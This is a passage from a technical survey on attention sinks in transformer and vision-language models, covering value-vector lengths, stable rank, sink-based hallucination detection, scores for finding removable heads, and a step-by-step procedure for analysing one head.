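One is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the typical length for other tokens in the same head. The other is the stable rank of the head's outputs. If the outputs at all positions form the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

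stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Stable rank is 1 when every output is a multiple of the same vector, and 2 when the outputs are spread equally over two perpendicular directions. A broadcast should have a stable rank near 1. But stable rank doesn't depend on the outputs' size, so a head whose outputs are all tiny could also have a stable rank of 1, which is why we also need the length ratio.

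In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank of about 1. The researchers tested the labels by intervening on the sinks in pretrained models and measuring how much the final patch vectors changed.

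| Intervention | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value vector from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The first row separates the two kinds of sink, but the last row does not, because removing attention from a no-op sink forces the head to use other tokens.

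In the second row, a vector from a different image worked fairly well as a substitute. This suggests that most of what these heads "broadcast" is the same for every image, like a fixed bias, rather than a summary of the particular image. In the artificial task, by contrast, the broadcast vector carried the content of the input.

The architecture affects which kind of sink appears. The researchers trained one ordinary vision transformer and one with explicit gates on the head outputs. They classed a sink as a no-op if its length ratio was at most 0.2 and as a broadcast if it was at least 0.5. Gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none and raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The paper concludes that gating shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. But the count uses only value vectors, not the gate applied after them, so some of the 3.80 broadcast sinks may add very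 little.

### Image sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model feeds image tokens and a written question into the same language model. People often assume that the attention from the question to the image shows which region the model used. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tested this assumption in ten models on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images. It counts an image token as a sink if the token gets at least 100 times its even share of the attention within the image and lies outside the object the question is about.

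Seven of the ten models had strong image sinks. The next table gives the sinks' share of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. It also gives the lengths of the vectors added by the image sinks and by the language model's own text sink, each divided by the length of the head's output.

| Model | Share of in-image attention | Image sinks' relative length | Text sink's relative length | Cosine of outputs with and without image sinks |
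|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, every layer can attend to the whole prompt. Their image sinks receive 29–77% of the attention to the image, but the vector they contribute is only 3–16% as long as the output. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the first figure counts only attention to the image, while the output also includes contributions from the text.

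An experiment in the same paper gives a rough correction. The researchers edited the sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, and nearly all of that attention went to the text sink. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67%. So the image sinks held something like a tenth of all the attention, which is close to their 11% relative length. (The layers behind the two figures differ, so the match is only approximate.)

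The image sinks in these models still add little, because the output they contribute to is mostly the text sink's short value vector. Their own value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, and they point in a similar direction to the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8. The last column of the table is therefore less informative than it looks, because removing a vector that points in a similar direction to the rest mainly shortens the output, and cosine is unaffected by length.

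The models' answers are better evidence. After the key edit, accuracy in these four models shifted by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first answer token hardly changed.

#### The exception in Gemma-4

Most layers of the Gemma-4 models attend only within a sliding window of recent tokens. When the prompt contains a large image, the question is too far from the text sink for these layers to reach it, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length. The vector they add is at least as long as the whole output, which is possible because the other tokens partly cancel it. In the smallest model, removing the sinks' contribution leaves an output almost at right angles to the original.

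Value-vector length separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in the four full-attention models, with an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. In the Gemma-4 models the AUC was 0.40, 0.56 and 0.08, so a search for short value vectors would miss their sinks. In the smallest model, which had the AUC of 0.08, sinks usually have longer value vectors than other image tokens.

The researchers also shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention then moved to the text before the image, and the strongest image token's attention fell to between a fifth and a third of its previous level. Shrinking an image also removes detail, but the result supports the idea that these tokens hold attention that would otherwise go to text. It doesn't show whether their long vectors carry image content or a fixed bias. Swapping in the sink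 vectors from another image, as in the vision transformer experiment, would test that.

#### Finding the heads that locate objects

Image sinks also affect the search for heads that locate the object in question. The object covers about 0.3% of the image, so that is its even share of image attention. Heads that gave sinks around 80% of their image attention gave the object about a tenth of its even share, though they could have given it the remaining 20%, which is more than 50 times its even share. Heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention gave the object 10 to 30 times its even share. Different heads therefore mostly handle attending to sinks and locating the object, and averaging all the heads into one map hides the ones that locate it.

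After the key edit, the most-attended image token fell on the object in 16–72% of images, depending on the model, compared with none before. The object ranked first because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it had gained attention.

### Sink scores in hallucination detectors

Some detectors use attention maps to predict whether a language model's answer is false. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces one called SinkProbe. For every head, it computes how much attention each token receives on average from itself and later tokens, and keeps the few highest scores. A simple classifier trained on labelled answers then uses these scores to predict hallucinations.

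SinkProbe had the best AUC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, with values between 0.76 and 0.90, though its lead was often about 0.01. It needs very few features, keeping only 1–4% of the scores when the researchers penalised the use of extra ones. The highest-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt, typically the start token, while lower-ranked sinks often came from the answer itself.

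SinkProbe never receives the value vectors, but the paper reports that the classifier relies mainly on sinks whose value vectors are long. If so, it has learned to favour the sinks that change the head's output most. The evidence is indirect. For each layer, the researchers compared the average length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers, then checked whether the layers with the largest differences were also the ones the classifier used most. On two datasets, both the difference and the classifier's reliance peaked in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers say the association is not universal and make no causal claim.

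A longer output can come from a sink with a long value vector, or from a sink with a short one losing attention, which opens the implicit gate and lets ordinary tokens add more. Sink scores and output lengths would be related under either explanation. To separate the two, one could train the same classifier on each token's attention weight multiplied by its value-vector length and see whether it does better.

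### Scores for inactive heads

The same choice between weights and outputs arises when researchers look for heads that do nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared six ways to score a head:

- average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is, measured by entropy
- length of the first token's value vector
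- average length of all the value vectors
- length of the head's output at the last position
- average length of its output over all positions

They also tried dividing each score by the average for its layer, which brought the total to twelve scores. The adjustment matters because typical value-vector lengths differ between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average length of 1.0 could be the highest in the first layer and the lowest in the last. The drawback is that if all the heads in a layer add little, none of them stands out.

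#### Which heads each score selects

The scores mostly select different heads. The researchers set each score's threshold to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Except for the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention, every other score had fewer than 19% of its selected heads among those with the most attention to the first token. Selecting heads at random would give an overlap of about 10%.

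This low overlap can occur because the first token's value vector, though short, differs in length between heads. A head that gives more attention to this sink can therefore have a larger output. Suppose that all the other value vectors have length 1. A head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.30 has an output at least 0.235 long, while a head that gives 85% to a sink with a value vector of length 0.05 has an output no longer than about 0.19.

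#### How many heads a model can do without

To test whether the selected heads were inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. For each score used to select heads, they found the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, within 1% of the original.

| Model | Removed by first-token attention | Removed by the best other score |
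|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Average output length with the layer adjustment was the best score in eight of the 14 models. The averages somewhat favour output-based scores, because they compare the best of eleven scores for each model, in the right-hand column, with a single score. Four versions of one OLMo model also account for much of the difference. Without them, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, and output length still leads, but by a smaller margin.

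First-token attention is an especially poor test for OLMo because its heads don't give the first token much attention. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the researchers had to set the threshold at an average weight of only 0.077. Heads just above that level aren't sink heads in any useful sense. First-token attention is therefore a poor general test, but a test that first finds where the model's sinks are might still work.

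The heads with low outputs aren't inactive either. With the layer adjustment, selecting 15% of the heads on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so a head could qualify with nearly half of its layer's average output. It is more accurate to call such heads removable, since the model loses little without them, perhaps because other heads provide the same information.

Removability can also change while the measured outputs look much the same. The researchers found that fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores across heads. Yet the share of removable heads rose from 8.3% in the base OLMo model to between 19% and 21% in its fine-tuned versions. It fell from 17.1% in Llama-3.1-8B to 11.0% in its instruction-tuned version.

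### Dormancy depends on the input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads to remove for every input, after computing the outputs they needed for the scores, so a head removed on one question could stay on the next. Their result therefore doesn't show that 12% of the heads could be permanently deleted from a model. The Llama 2 head described earlier, which is dormant on Wikipedia text but needed for computer code, shows why permanently removing a fixed set of heads would be risky.

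Induction heads are another example. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later another "Mrs", the head can help predict "Dalloway". At most positions in ordinary text it has nothing to copy, so it attends to the first token. It becomes active on repeated sequences, so a survey that used only ordinary prose might label it dormant and miss one of the model's clearer mechanisms.

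An average over positions can make such a head look inactive even when the text does activate it. Suppose its output has length 0.1 at 95% of positions and 4 at the other 5%, for an average of about 0.30. In a layer where the average across heads is 1, this head would fall below the 0.457 threshold, although at some positions it adds four times as much as a typical head. Recording the highest outputs as well as the average would prevent this mistake.

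Text length also affects the scores. In a left-to-right model, early positions have few tokens to attend to, so a head that spreads its attention evenly would have an average first-token weight of 18% on a text of 20 tokens, but only 0.7% on one of 1,000. This may help explain why the first-token score gave such different results across three tests of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. On MMLU, which used five worked examples per prompt, the selected heads were concentrated in later layers and included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with no worked examples, they included more than half of the heads in layer 3.

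The layer-adjusted output score gave similar percentages for each layer on all three tests. That makes it a steadier measure, but two inputs can deactivate different heads in a layer even when they deactivate the same number.

### A procedure for one head

The checks below are ordered from least to most work. Each one rules out some explanations of a head's attention pattern and leaves others for the next.

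1. Plot the attention weights for several texts. Check first what the software displays. BertViz, a widely used viewer, draws attention weights, while CircuitsVis draws whatever matrix the user supplies. If the model has a learned sink term, make sure the plot doesn't rescale each row to sum to 1. A weight of zero rules out any direct contribution from that token through this head. A high weight rules out very little.

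2. Plot value-weighted attention, using lengths after the output matrix and including any explicit gate. Use one colour scale for all positions, because rescaling each row would make a nearly silent position look as busy as an active one. If every weighted length at a position is tiny, that rules out a large output there, but long ones don't guarantee one. In models with value biases, state whether the lengths include the bias.

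3. Check direction. Compare the length of the output with the sum of the weighted lengths to see how much the vectors cancel, then compare outputs between positions. A stable rank well above 1 rules out the broadcast of a single vector. If it is close to 1, compare the shared vector across unrelated texts to see whether it is just a fixed bias.

4. Divide the output's length by the length of the residual stream it joins. A low ratio rules out a large direct change to the stream, but not a small change that a later layer amplifies.

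5. Vary the inputs. Include prose, computer code, repeated random sequences and texts of different lengths, and record the largest outputs as well as the averages. One input on which the head has a large output is enough to reject the label "always dormant". No number of quiet inputs can prove that label, because the head may respond to something the tests left out.

6. Intervene, and report exactly what changed. Setting the head's whole output to zero tests whether the model needs the head on those inputs. For a sink, zeroing the value vector tests what it adds, deleting it also tests its role as a gate, and swapping in the vector from another text tests whether the content is specific. If removing the head does no damage, it may still have a function that other heads can take over, so repeat the test with similar heads removed together.
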